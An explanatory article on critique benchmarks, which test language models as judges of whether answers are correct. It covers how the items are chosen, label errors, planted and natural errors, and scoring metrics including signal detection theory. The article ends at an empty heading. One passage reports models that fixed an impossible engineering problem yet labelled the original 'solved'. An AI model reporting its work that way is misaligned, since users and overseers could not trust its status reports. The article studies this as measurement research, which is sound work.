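# Critique benchmarks: measuring whether language models can judge answers as correct or incorrect

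## What is a critique benchmark, and how does it differ from a test of answering?

A critique benchmark is a standard set of test items that measures how well a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can tell right answers from wrong ones. In most tests of language models, the model answers a question, and a program or a person marks the answer. In a critique benchmark, the model is given a question and an answer that a model wrote earlier, and it must decide whether the answer is correct.

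The model that wrote the answer is the generator, and the model that judges it is the critic. The critic usually writes an analysis, called the critique, and ends with a one-word verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The people who built the benchmark already know which answers are correct and have labeled them, so a program can score the critic by comparing its verdicts with the labels.

### A worked example

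*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defines critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". Each item in its benchmark contains a question, a response, and a label that marks the response as correct or incorrect. The critic sees the question and the response but not the label.

One item in a critique benchmark is a word problem about razors. Heather's razors come in packs of four and cost $4 a pack. The store has a buy-one-get-one-free offer, and Heather also has a $2 coupon. If she takes two packs, how much does each razor cost in cents? Google's PaLM-2-L, which generated the answer, calculated a price of $8 for the two packs, subtracted the coupon to get $6, and divided by eight razors to get 75 cents. That answer is wrong because the second pack is free, so Heather pays $4 minus the $2 coupon. The eight razors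 cost her $2, or 25 cents each.

The generator misread one phrase but did the arithmetic correctly, so a critic that only rechecks the sums will pass the answer. In the published example, the critic identified that the solution included a charge for the free pack, calculated the 25 cents itself, and gave the verdict "incorrect".

The critic was again PaLM-2-L, judging its own solution. When the researchers sampled the model's answers to this question repeatedly, the right answer came up 0.93 times as often as the most common wrong one. A vote among those samples would have chosen the wrong answer, yet the model found the error when it was shown a wrong solution. Luo and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that producing an answer and judging one are separate tasks, even for one model on one question.

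For each item, the prompt asks the critic to act as a schoolteacher reviewing a student's solution, gives a few worked examples, and states that no reference answer is available. The critic writes its analysis and ends with a line giving its judgment, which a program extracts. If the line is missing, the program records the judgment as "correct". Only the judgment is scored, so a critic that rejected the razor answer for a bad reason would score as well as one that noticed the free pack.

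Here is the same problem as an item in each kind of test:

| | Generation test | Critique test |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | The razor problem | The razor problem and the 75-cent solution |
| What the model returns | Its own solution, ending in a number | A critique, ending in "correct" or "incorrect" |
| What earns the point | The number is 25 | The verdict matches the hidden label, here "incorrect" |
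| What guessing earns | Near 0 for open answers | About 50% if half the responses are correct |

The bottom row matters most for interpreting published scores. Luo and colleagues' benchmark holds 1,617 correct and 1,617 incorrect responses, so random guessing would get half of them right. PaLM-2-L scored 54.14% on the programming items, about four points better than guessing. Solving 54% of a set of programming problems, by contrast, would show that a model knew something about programming.

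For the same reason a model's two scores cannot simply be set against each other. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CriticBench*, tested models on both tasks. Meta's LLaMA-2-70b answered 55.53% of the questions correctly and scored 52.48 as a critic, which looks like rough parity until one learns that random verdicts would have scored 50.80. (Their critic score is F1, a measure that combines how many of the wrong answers a critic flags with how many of its flags are right.)

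### Why anyone wants a separate test

Language models now grade other models' work, sort training data, and check their own drafts. All of these tasks consist of judging, often without a correct answer to compare against.

A system from the Chinese company DeepSeek does all of them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a critic on mathematical proofs that experts had scored, then used the critic's scores as the reward for training a generator. As the generator improved, they ran the critic many times on each new proof, used a further check to test whether the faults it reported were real, and turned the results into new training labels. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling. They also trained the generator to assess its own proofs and rewarded it for reporting their faults. A weakness in the critic would affect the whole system. If the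 critic passes a certain kind of bad proof, the generator is rewarded for writing more of them.

Language models now also mark longer and messier work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested models that check the output of research and coding agents against detailed lists of criteria, and found substantial noise in even advanced models' verdicts.

A model that is good at answering mathematics questions is also good at marking them, up to a point, but research on training gives one reason to doubt that an ordinary exam score can replace a test of judging. Shao and colleagues report that models whose training rewarded only correct final answers often call a proof valid when it contains obvious logical flaws. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compared training on answering with training on judging. Models trained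 only to answer became marginally better at judging, and in some cases worse, while models trained to judge their own solutions also became good at judging another model's. This suggests that answering and judging are not a single skill, since training on answering would otherwise have improved judging more.

Comparisons across models also show that two models can differ widely in answering but hardly at all in judging. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has one test of writing university-level proofs and another of judging them, the second with 888 model-written proofs that experts had assessed. On the undergraduate problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.0 for its proofs and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.5. As critics, the two were almost equal. Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs and rejected 37.9% of the invalid ones, while gpt-oss-120b accepted 95.2%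 and rejected 38.7%.

The proof-writing scores may contain errors because they come from an automatic grader, which is itself a critic, but its mistakes would have to be very lopsided to produce a gap of 38 points. The two abilities are still related. GPT-5.5, the best proof writer in the study, also scored within a fraction of a point of the top model as a critic. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which uses questions about audio recordings, also found the two abilities positively related, but with enough exceptions that it recommends testing them separately.

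### Verdicts and their neighbours

Researchers ask critics for several kinds of output, and the results are not interchangeable. A binary verdict labels one answer correct or incorrect. Error localisation means naming the first step where a solution goes wrong. A pairwise choice picks the better of two answers. A numerical score places an answer on a scale, such as the 0, 0.5 and 1 that Shao and colleagues use for proofs. Written feedback describes an answer's faults in prose and must itself be graded.

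The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) sorts judging tasks by how many answers the model sees at once and by whether it returns a score, a ranking or a selection. Setting a pass mark turns a score into a verdict of correct or incorrect. A choice between two answers doesn't show whether either is correct, because a critic may rightly prefer one when both are wrong. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) accordingly treats preference decisions and correctness decisions as different units when it measures accuracy.

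The "first wrong step" can be ambiguous, because model-written proofs often contain a harmless slip well before the error that invalidates the proof. Kong and colleagues therefore had their experts read each proof to the end and record repairable errors separately from the first fatal one.

Noticing that the question itself is faulty is another skill that is easy to mistake for critique. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave models mechanics problems along with altered versions that no physical system could satisfy. Here too, skill at solving problems did not reliably predict skill at rejecting impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 sound problems and rejected 28 of 30 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7.

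The choice of status labels made a large difference. In a later run, Opus 4.8 rejected 9 of the 30 impossible problems when it could report "solved" or "cannot solve", and all 30 when the second option became "flawed", with space to name the defect. Three newer models failed to reject an impossible problem 12 times in total. In 11 of those replies, the model described the flaw and answered a corrected version, but still reported the original as "solved". These problems had faulty questions rather than faulty answers, but critics can also write an analysis that contradicts their final field, and a program that reads only that field will miss the contradiction.

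### With and without the answer key

In much "LLM-as-a-judge" work, the grading model is given the question, an answer to grade and the correct answer, and decides whether the two answers match. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) calls this reference-based evaluation and contrasts it with reference-free evaluation, in which the model is not given the correct answer. Critique benchmarks, as defined here, are reference-free.

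A very small model can judge answers when it has a reference answer to compare them with. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a lightweight text classifier that does this reliably, taking about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) compares judging with and without an answer key. The study collected 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells and computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 experimental devices. With the key, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 99.4% of the answers correctly and accepted 0.1% of the wrong ones. Without it, the model judged 84.9% correctly, accepting 11.1% of the wrong answers and rejecting 30.7% of the right ones.

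The fall is worse than it looks because only 20.4% of the answers were correct. A critic that rejected every answer would have been right 79.6% of the time. Opus 5.5 beat that by about five points, while the smaller open model Qwen3-14B scored far below it, at 55.2%.

Solar-cell statistics are an unusually hard case, though. Many of the questions ask for something like a median over many published devices, which no critic can work out from the question alone, and a handful of retrieved passages barely helped (agreement rose to 86.1%). The razor problem contains everything a critic needs, so the size of the drop will not carry over to school mathematics. But a high score with an answer key is clearly no evidence that a critic can judge answers without one.

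### Judging oneself and judging others

The task is called self-critique when a model judges its own answers and cross-critique when it judges another model's. Luo and colleagues tested both by having PaLM-2 models of several sizes judge their own answers and each other's.

Most published scores come closer to cross-critique because a benchmark's answers stay fixed while new critics are released. Lin and colleagues took their answers from eight models in the LLaMA, Vicuna and GPT families, so a critic from outside that group judges only other models' work, and its score does not directly measure how well it checks its own. Shao and colleagues found during training that a generator that had to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call the proof correct, even when their separate critic easily found flaws.

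### Three benchmarks called CriticBench

The task grew out of *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to point out flaws in summaries. They treated answering, judging whether an answer has flaws, and writing a critique as separate tasks. In October 2023, Luo and colleagues introduced CriticBench, a benchmark covering school mathematics, programming and factual questions.

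Two other groups then used the name *CriticBench* too, both in February 2024. Lin and colleagues' version draws on 15 existing datasets and scores each model separately on answering, critiquing, and correcting faulty answers. Lan, Zhang and colleagues had renamed theirs *CriticEval* by October 2024, but early copies still carry the old title, and older papers may cite it that way.

CriticEval is also the furthest from testing right and wrong verdicts, because the critic is never asked simply to call an answer correct or incorrect. It covers nine tasks, from translation to coding, and four skills: giving feedback on an answer, comparing two answers, correcting an answer, and rating someone else's feedback. CriticEval scores the critic's numerical ratings by how well they track human ratings, and GPT-4 grades the critic's written comments using human-revised examples as a guide. A "60 on CriticBench"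 may therefore mean that 60% of a model's verdicts were right, that it scored 60 at detecting wrong answers, or that it averaged 60 over four different skills. Readers can tell which only from the authors' names.

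## How is a critique benchmark built?

The quickest way to build a critique benchmark is to run a model on an old exam and grade its answers with the exam's key. Most of these answers are of little use for testing critics. Some questions are so easy that the model never gets them wrong, and many wrong answers contain blunders that any critic would catch. A few answers are marked wrong only because the key is faulty. Builders therefore put much of their effort into choosing which answers to keep, and a critic's score depends heavily on those choices.

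### From 780,000 answers to 3,234

Luo and colleagues started with three public test sets. GSM8K contains school word problems like the one about razors, HumanEval has 164 Python programming tasks, and TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. A program can mark the answers to all three. It compares the model's number with the correct one for GSM8K, runs the tests that come with each HumanEval task, and checks which option the model picked in a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

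The answers came from PaLM-2 models in five sizes plus, for the programming tasks, a version with extra training on code. Each model answered every GSM8K and TruthfulQA question 64 times and every programming task 100 times, with some randomness so that the answers differed. This gave 780,000 usable answers, all labeled automatically. The researchers used only PaLM-2 because other companies' usage rules might have restricted the release of the data.

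They then sampled one correct and one incorrect answer per question from each generator, which cut the pool to about 15,000. For the incorrect answers, they wanted "convincing wrong answers", a term from earlier work on mathematical reasoning. In GSM8K and TruthfulQA, this meant a response that ended in the model's most frequent wrong answer. In HumanEval, it meant a program that failed at least one test but passed more tests than the other failing programs.

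Only plausible errors separate weak critics from strong ones, because even a weak critic can reject nonsense. A mistake that a model makes repeatedly probably looks plausible to other models too, whereas a one-off wrong answer may be garbled. Likewise, a program that fails one test out of ten usually handles ordinary inputs and breaks on an unusual one.

For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the researchers also favoured longer responses, because solutions with more reasoning steps are more often right. This leaves fewer lucky guesses among the correct responses and more thorough-looking solutions among the incorrect ones. They dropped the two smallest generators because their answers were so poor.

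### Choosing questions that divide the model

The last cut, from 15,000 items to 3,234, depended on the questions. Luo and colleagues measured how divided a model was over each one by counting how often each final answer appeared among its samples:

- Uncertainty rate = count of the second most frequent answer ÷ count of the most frequent answer
- Certainty score = −log₂(uncertainty rate)
- Correctness rate = count of the right answer ÷ count of the most frequent wrong answer

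(They don't state the base of the logarithm, but their printed examples fit base 2.)

Suppose a shop sells pens at $3 each and gives every fourth pen free, and a model answers the question "What do 12 pens cost?" 100 times. Three pens are free, so the correct answer is $27. The model answers $27 in 40 samples, $36 in 32 samples (ignoring the offer), and $33 in 18 samples (counting only one free pen). The remaining 10 samples have various other answers.

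The uncertainty rate is 32 ÷ 40 = 0.8, and the certainty score is −log₂(0.8), or about 0.32. The correctness rate is 40 ÷ 32 = 1.25. The convincing wrong answer is $36, so the benchmark's incorrect response would come from the 32 samples that gave that answer.

Here is the pen question next to two others, again with 100 samples each:

| | Pen question | Easy question | Question the model nearly always fails |
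|---|---|---|---|
| Samples with the right answer | 40 | 90 | 4 |
| Samples with the most frequent wrong answer | 32 | 5 | 80 |
| Samples with the next most frequent wrong answer | 18 | 3 | 10 |
| Uncertainty rate | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Certainty score | 0.32 | 4.17 | 3.00 |
| Correctness rate | 1.25 | 18 | 0.05 |

Computing the correctness rate requires an answer key, but computing the certainty score does not. The last column shows that a model can be quite certain and still be wrong. A vote among the samples picks the right answer when the correctness rate is above 1 and a wrong one when it is below 1. Luo and colleagues kept GSM8K questions with a rate between about 0.35 and 1.41, and TruthfulQA questions with a rate between 0.35 and 2.83. They chose these limits partly so that each source would supply about 1,000 items.

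Dropping the easy questions makes sense because they do little to separate strong models from weak ones. Dropping questions that a model always fails also makes sense, because they may be too hard or have a wrong key. Wrong keys are common among such questions. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs. Of all the labels, 11.1% were wrong, but the figure was 61% for images where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the label. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied the same idea to statistics exams, rechecking each multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys in a 28-question exam.

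HumanEval was an exception because it has only 164 tasks, so the researchers couldn't remove many. They also couldn't take a vote among programs, so they used the ratio of correct to incorrect programs in place of the correctness rate. They removed only the tasks where correct programs outnumbered incorrect ones, so the programming items include the tasks that the models almost always failed. This probably helps explain why PaLM-2-L did little better than guessing on the programming items.

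It also leaves that part of the benchmark vulnerable to faulty tests. If one of a task's tests is wrong, a correct program will fail that test and pass all the others. The rule for convincing wrong answers selects this kind of program, and the benchmark will label it "incorrect".

### A broader set with a second opinion on the labels

Lin and colleagues aimed for variety, drawing on 15 datasets that cover mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles, programming, and what they call algorithmic tasks, such as counting the objects in a list. Eight generators, from small LLaMA-2 and Vicuna models up to GPT-4, answered the questions. The researchers removed responses without valid reasoning and sampled the rest at random, which left 3,825 items, 51.63% of them wrong. Because they didn't select for plausible errors or for items that divided models, the mistakes should be closer to what these generators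 ordinarily produce, including obvious ones.

To label each response as correct or incorrect, a program first compared it with the answer key, and GPT-4 then assessed it separately. When the two disagreed, a person decided the label.

In one case, the question asked how long two machines would take to make 10 yo-yos between them if one produced a yo-yo every 6 minutes and the other every 9. The correct answer was option C, 36 minutes. The generator calculated 120 minutes and wrote "C) 120". The program marked the response correct because the letter matched. GPT-4 marked it wrong, and the human reviewer agreed with GPT-4.

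Another response was a program meant to pick out words whose length is a prime number. It checked only for lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 7, so it would miss an 11-letter word, but none of the tests contained one. Its final label was also "wrong". Other corrections changed a label from wrong to right, as when the grading program had rejected "Polk County" because the answer key said "polk".

Under Luo and colleagues' rules, the yo-yo answer would have counted as correct, and a critic that rejected it for its nonsensical reasoning would have been marked wrong. Labels based only on the final answer therefore penalise critics for reading the reasoning carefully. This problem is worst with multiple-choice questions, where a bad argument can easily lead to the right option, and matters less when the answer is a number and no options are given.

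People checked only the items where GPT-4 and the program disagreed, so if both made the same mistake, the wrong label stayed. GPT-4 was also one of the critics under test, and on those items it would probably repeat its earlier verdict and be marked correct.

### Natural errors and planted errors

Both of these datasets use natural errors, meaning mistakes a generator made while trying to answer. The alternative is to plant errors in correct solutions. The builder then knows what each error is and where it is, and can control how many there are. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), which tested people as critics, planted one error in each of 42 solutions because natural errors were too hard to control.

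Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to insert errors that undermine the main claims of scientific papers, but in early trials the models sometimes produced superficial or stylistic mistakes instead. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested automatic review systems on contradictions it had planted in papers and on real mistakes, and every system did worse on the real mistakes. These may also have been of a different kind, so planting may not explain the whole difference.

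Scores on planted errors also depend on which model planted them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had GPT-4o write a correct and a flawed answer to each question, then asked seven models to pick the better one. Most scored above 90% on most measures. When a second model planted the errors, the scores changed, but the ranking of the critics stayed much the same on the measures compared. GPT-4o came sixth out of seven, so it had no visible advantage from having written the test. A planted-error benchmark therefore seems better suited to ranking critics than to estimating how many real errors they will catch.

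Training experiments also suggest that planted mistakes differ from the ones models make themselves. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to notice and fix planted mistakes. The models hardly got better at fixing their own, even when the planted mistakes covered their usual ones well.

The choice between planted and natural errors can leave readers with opposite impressions of current models. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six recent models accepted only 1.0% of short programs with planted bugs. But Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs in AdvancedMathBench, where the errors were natural. Proofs and short programs are very different, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of planting errors.

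### Weak and strong generators

Weaker generators tend to make more obvious mistakes, so a benchmark built from their answers is easier. If a benchmark mixes weak and strong generators, an answer's style can reveal which model wrote it, and therefore how likely it is to be correct.

GPT-4 answered 74.33% of Lin and colleagues' questions correctly, and the small model Vicuna-7b answered 31.95% correctly. If a benchmark took half its answers from each model at those rates, a critic could be right about 71% of the time by accepting every answer in GPT-4's style and rejecting every answer in Vicuna's, without checking any of them. Lin and colleagues' actual set also includes answers from six other models, which makes this strategy less effective, but random sampling doesn't rule it out.

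Luo and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect answer from the same generator for each question, so knowing which model wrote an answer doesn't help predict its label. The resulting even split is artificial, since few real generators are wrong exactly half the time.

### Hard for whom?

The correctness rate depends on both the question and the model. The pen question counts as moderately difficult because one imaginary model gave mixed answers to it, but a better model might answer $27 every time. Luo and colleagues selected their questions based on how uncertain PaLM-2 models from 2023 were about them. There is no reason to think a model built in 2026 would be uncertain about the same questions.

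Items selected to be hard can be only slightly harder for models to judge. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning with planted errors, includes a hard subset of 700 items chosen from 6,500. Each item in the subset comes from a question that GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly eight times out of eight, and its planted error leaves the final answer unchanged. The selection also favoured less severe errors. Nine frontier models scored an average of only 1.5 points lower on this subset than on the full set.

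Selecting items by the critics' own mistakes is worse because it is circular. Li and colleagues formed one hard subset from items that at least one of their seven critics had got wrong. Those critics were bound to score lower on it than on the full set, and another critic with different weaknesses might find it easy. To avoid this, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro make a second subset of 139 harder items without using the critics' errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro was itself one of the seven critics, so even this subset isn't fully independent of them.

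### What wrong labels do to the score

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a critic that judges every answer perfectly will disagree with those labels and score 95%. More generally, suppose that a critic is right a share *a* of the time, that a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and that the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. The critic scores a point when it and the label are both right or both wrong, so

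measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a critic that is 99% accurate scores 94.1%, and one that is 96% accurate scores 91.4%. The second critic makes four times as many mistakes as the first, but its measured error rate (8.6% against 5.9%) is only about one and a half times as high. This distortion is large for nearly perfect critics and negligible for critics close to guessing, as most were in 2023.

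A rate of 5% is realistic. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked 300 GSM8K questions and found one wrong answer key and 26 badly written questions, or 9% in total, although their introduction says 5%. One of the bad questions mentions ten cattle stalls and later "the twenty stalls". A critic can defend either verdict on an answer to such a question. Vendrow and colleagues also found problems with up to 30% of the examples in reading-comprehension sets, including the HotpotQA questions that Lin and colleagues also used.

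Datasets made to test judges have the same problem. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks, four of them built to test models as judges. They flagged an item when stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to agree with its label. This method flagged about 5% of the items, and some of the errors came unchanged from GSM8K and other sources. In RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs, it flagged 1% to 3% of the mathematics items, where the label depends on a known answer, but 32% of the hardest chat items, where it is often unclear which answer is better.

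Farrag's study shows how such errors can affect a finding about critics. It reused an earlier dataset by Jin and Chen that pairs correct programs with buggy ones. In the MBPP part, the test code defined its checks but never ran them, so all 533 reference programs and 252 buggy ones passed. Once the checks ran, 507 of the reference programs passed and none of the buggy ones did. In the HumanEval part, 17 of the 164 supposedly correct programs failed a stronger set of tests.

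Farrag first removed the programs whose labels failed this audit. On the rest, the six critics rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain and fix the fault. A closer check then found real defects in many of these rejected programs. Correcting their labels lowered the two figures to 3.7% and 5.9%, so the apparent harm from asking for an explanation and a fix shrank from 5.4 to 2.2 percentage points. The corrected figures are probably somewhat too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a critic had rejected, and a faulty program that every critic accepted could easily still count as correct.

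Contamination, meaning that a model has seen test material during training, can raise scores. GSM8K, HumanEval and TruthfulQA have been public since 2021. A critic that has memorized the correct answer to a question can simply compare it with the answer being judged, even if the critic has never seen the benchmark's own items.

Wrong labels can help show whether a model has learned a benchmark's labels, since it otherwise has little reason to agree with them. Land and Bikel tested reward models, which are trained to score answers. Most agreed with the suspect labels in the judging benchmarks about 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78%. It may have seen the test items in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the developers had not released the training data.

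## How should a critic be scored?

The same set of verdicts can score 50% or 90%, depending on the formula. The usual formulas measure different things, and some give a high score to a critic that checks nothing.

Suppose that a generator answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A critic then judges all the answers:

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
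| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

This critic rarely rejects a correct answer, but it accepts more than half of the wrong ones. The counts are made up, but the rates are close to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120b on the proofs in AdvancedMathBench.

### From counts to scores

Here are the common measures, with the scores of a second critic that accepts everything unread:

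| Measure | Formula | Example critic | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 84% | 80% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | correct answers accepted ÷ all correct answers | 95% | 100% |
| True negative rate (TNR) | wrong answers rejected ÷ all wrong answers | 40% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR) ÷ 2 | 67.5% | 50% |
| Balanced F1 | 2 × TPR × TNR ÷ (TPR + TNR) | 56.3% | 0% |
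| Precision of rejections | wrong answers rejected ÷ all answers rejected | 66.7% | undefined |
| F1 for detecting errors | 2 × precision × TNR ÷ (precision + TNR) | 50% | 0% by convention |
| Verifier gain | (correct answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted) − (correct answers ÷ all answers) | 6.4 points | 0 points |

Accuracy makes the example critic look better than it is. It scores 84%, but accepting every answer would score 80%, so its checking adds four percentage points. Accuracy becomes more misleading as the mix of correct and incorrect answers becomes more uneven. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, point out that valid solutions to hard research problems are rare, so a critic can reject every valid solution and still be highly accurate.

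Balanced accuracy removes this problem by giving the two classes equal weight, regardless of size. A critic that always returns the same verdict scores 50%. *VerifierBench* (2026), which evaluates checking programs written by language models, uses a rescaled version, TPR + TNR − 100, so that a constant verdict scores 0 and a perfect critic scores 100. The example critic would score 35.

Balanced F1 penalizes a critic for being more accurate on correct answers than on incorrect ones, or the reverse. A coin toss scores 50% on both balanced F1 and balanced accuracy, but a constant verdict scores 0 on balanced F1. The choice of metric can therefore change how far apart two critics seem. On AdvancedMathBench, GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, a much more even record than Opus 4.8's. The gap between the two models is about 9 points in balanced accuracy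 and almost 22 in balanced F1.

Lin and colleagues' CriticBench uses F1 for detecting errors, which doesn't count the 76 correct answers that the example critic rightly accepted. It also rewards rejecting more answers when errors are common. In their set, 51.63% of the answers are wrong, so a critic that rejected everything would have a precision of 51.63% and catch every error, for an F1 of 68.1. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4 was the only model they tested that scored higher.

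None of these formulas helps much if one class has too few answers. The example critic's TNR is computed from 20 wrong answers, so catching one more would raise it by five percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 22% to 61%.

Benchmarks also treat missing verdicts differently. Luo and colleagues recorded them as "correct", which raises the TPR of a critic that often fails to finish. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts each one as half an acceptance, and *VerifierBench* gives them no credit. A critic that runs out of space on long answers could rank quite differently under these three rules.

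### What the generator gains

TPR and TNR describe the critic alone. Someone using it as a filter needs to know how much more accurate the accepted answers are than the unfiltered ones. Lu, Teehan and colleagues call this difference verifier gain in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025). The example critic accepts 88 answers, of which 76, or 86.4%, are correct. The generator was right 80% of the time, so the gain is 6.4 points.

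The idea comes from rejection sampling, in which the generator keeps producing answers until the critic accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the expected accuracy of the accepted answer approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct. (In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the formula predicted the measured improvement better with ten attempts than with three.)

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a convenient way to work out the share for other generators, provided that the critic's TPR and TNR stay the same:

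odds that an accepted answer is correct = odds before judging × TPR ÷ (1 − TNR)

In the example, the odds that an answer is correct start at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. When the critic accepts an answer, those odds are multiplied by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.58, which gives 76 to 12, or 6.33 to 1. The same critic would produce a gain of 11.3 points with a generator that is right half the time, but only 1.8 points with one that is right 95% of the time. Verifier gain therefore can't be used to compare critics that judged different generators.

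A high gain can also be misleading. Suppose the 20 wrong answers in the example all belong to questions that the generator never gets right. Rejecting eight of them would improve the accepted pool, which helps someone who plans to leave rejected questions unanswered. It wouldn't help someone who plans to resample, because the generator would just produce more wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by calculating the share of correct answers for each question and then averaging over the questions.

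The measure also ignores waste. A critic that accepted one correct answer and threw away the other 79 would have the largest possible gain, 20 points. Nie and colleagues, who want to save experts' time without losing rare discoveries, therefore fix the share of valid solutions that the critic may reject, for example at 5%, and then compare critics by TNR. They translate the result into the number of solutions an expert must read for each valid one that gets through:

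solutions read = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) ÷ (p × TPR)

Here *p* is the share of solutions that are valid. If 5% are valid, an expert without a critic reads 20 solutions to find a valid one. With the example critic, the expert reads 13, and if that critic had a TNR of 80% and the same TPR, the expert would read 5.

### Which answers are "positive"?

The formulas for TPR and TNR above treat correct answers as the positive class, as do Lu and colleagues and Nie and colleagues. In their papers, a "false negative" is a correct answer that the critic rejected. Lin and colleagues and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instead count detected errors as positive, so a false negative is a wrong answer that the critic accepted.

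A reader who mixes these up can badly misunderstand a result. When Nie and colleagues hold the false negative rate below 5%, the critic discards fewer than 5% of the valid solutions, but it may still miss most of the errors.

F1 also depends on which class is treated as positive, even when the verdicts stay the same, so a score means little unless the paper specifies the class. The example critic's F1 is 50% when errors are the positive class. When correct answers are the positive class, its precision is 86.4%, its recall is 95%, and its F1 is 90.5%. Even the critic that accepts everything then has an F1 of 88.9%.

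Some studies of step-by-step judging count a wrong solution as caught only if the critic also identifies the first faulty step. Their "TNR" is therefore stricter than the one in the table, and usually lower.

### Ability and strictness

One critic may catch more errors than another because it is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or only because it rejects more answers, right and wrong alike. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two explanations.

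The theory assumes that each answer gives the critic some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong answers give more on average, but the amounts for right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves. The critic rejects any answer for which the evidence is above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the cut-off's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

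Both come from two rates. *H* is the share of wrong answers that the critic rejects, which is the TNR, and *F* is the share of correct answers that it rejects, which is 1 − TPR:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function *z* turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. Because *z* is infinite at 0 and 1, researchers slightly adjust rates of 0 or 1 before applying it. A negative *c* means the critic is quick to reject answers, and a positive *c* means it is lenient.

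For the example critic, *H* is 0.40 and *F* is 0.05, which gives a d′ of 1.39 and a *c* of 0.95. With a stricter cut-off but the same ability to tell right from wrong, it might reject 15 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 8, and 19 of the 80 correct ones instead of 4. Its d′ would still be 1.39, but *c* would be close to 0. This change in cut-off alone would lower accuracy from 84% to 76%, raise balanced accuracy from 67.5% to 75.6%, and almost double verifier gain, to 12.4 points.

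The formulas give Opus 4.8 a d′ of 1.49 and a criterion of 1.05 on Kong and colleagues' rates for university-level proofs, and GPT-5.5 a d′ of 1.42 and a criterion of 0.09. So the gap of almost 22 points in balanced F1 may come entirely from a difference in strictness, with the two models about equally able to tell valid proofs from invalid ones. The calculation assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, which a single pair of rates per model can't confirm.

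An experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues shows that a critic's cut-off can move even when the task stays the same. (Their paper shares the title *Beyond Accuracy* with the unrelated study of statistics exams.) Five critics judged restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke one, and they could always see the customer review that revealed the broken requirement. The researchers then added increasingly detailed accounts of how the recommending model had supposedly checked its work.

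The critics became more suspicious when given such accounts, although one might expect them to accept more errors. They rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with the most elaborate one, and their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Sensitivity did not fall (d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68), while *c* went from −0.94 to −1.58. The sensitivity figures are rough because the critics caught nearly all of the errors throughout, leaving very few misses to estimate from.

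The value of the extra suspicion depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A detailed account reduced missed errors from 1.4% to zero but increased wrongly rejected work by 21 percentage points. Chen and colleagues calculate that this is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false rejection.

### What moves strictness

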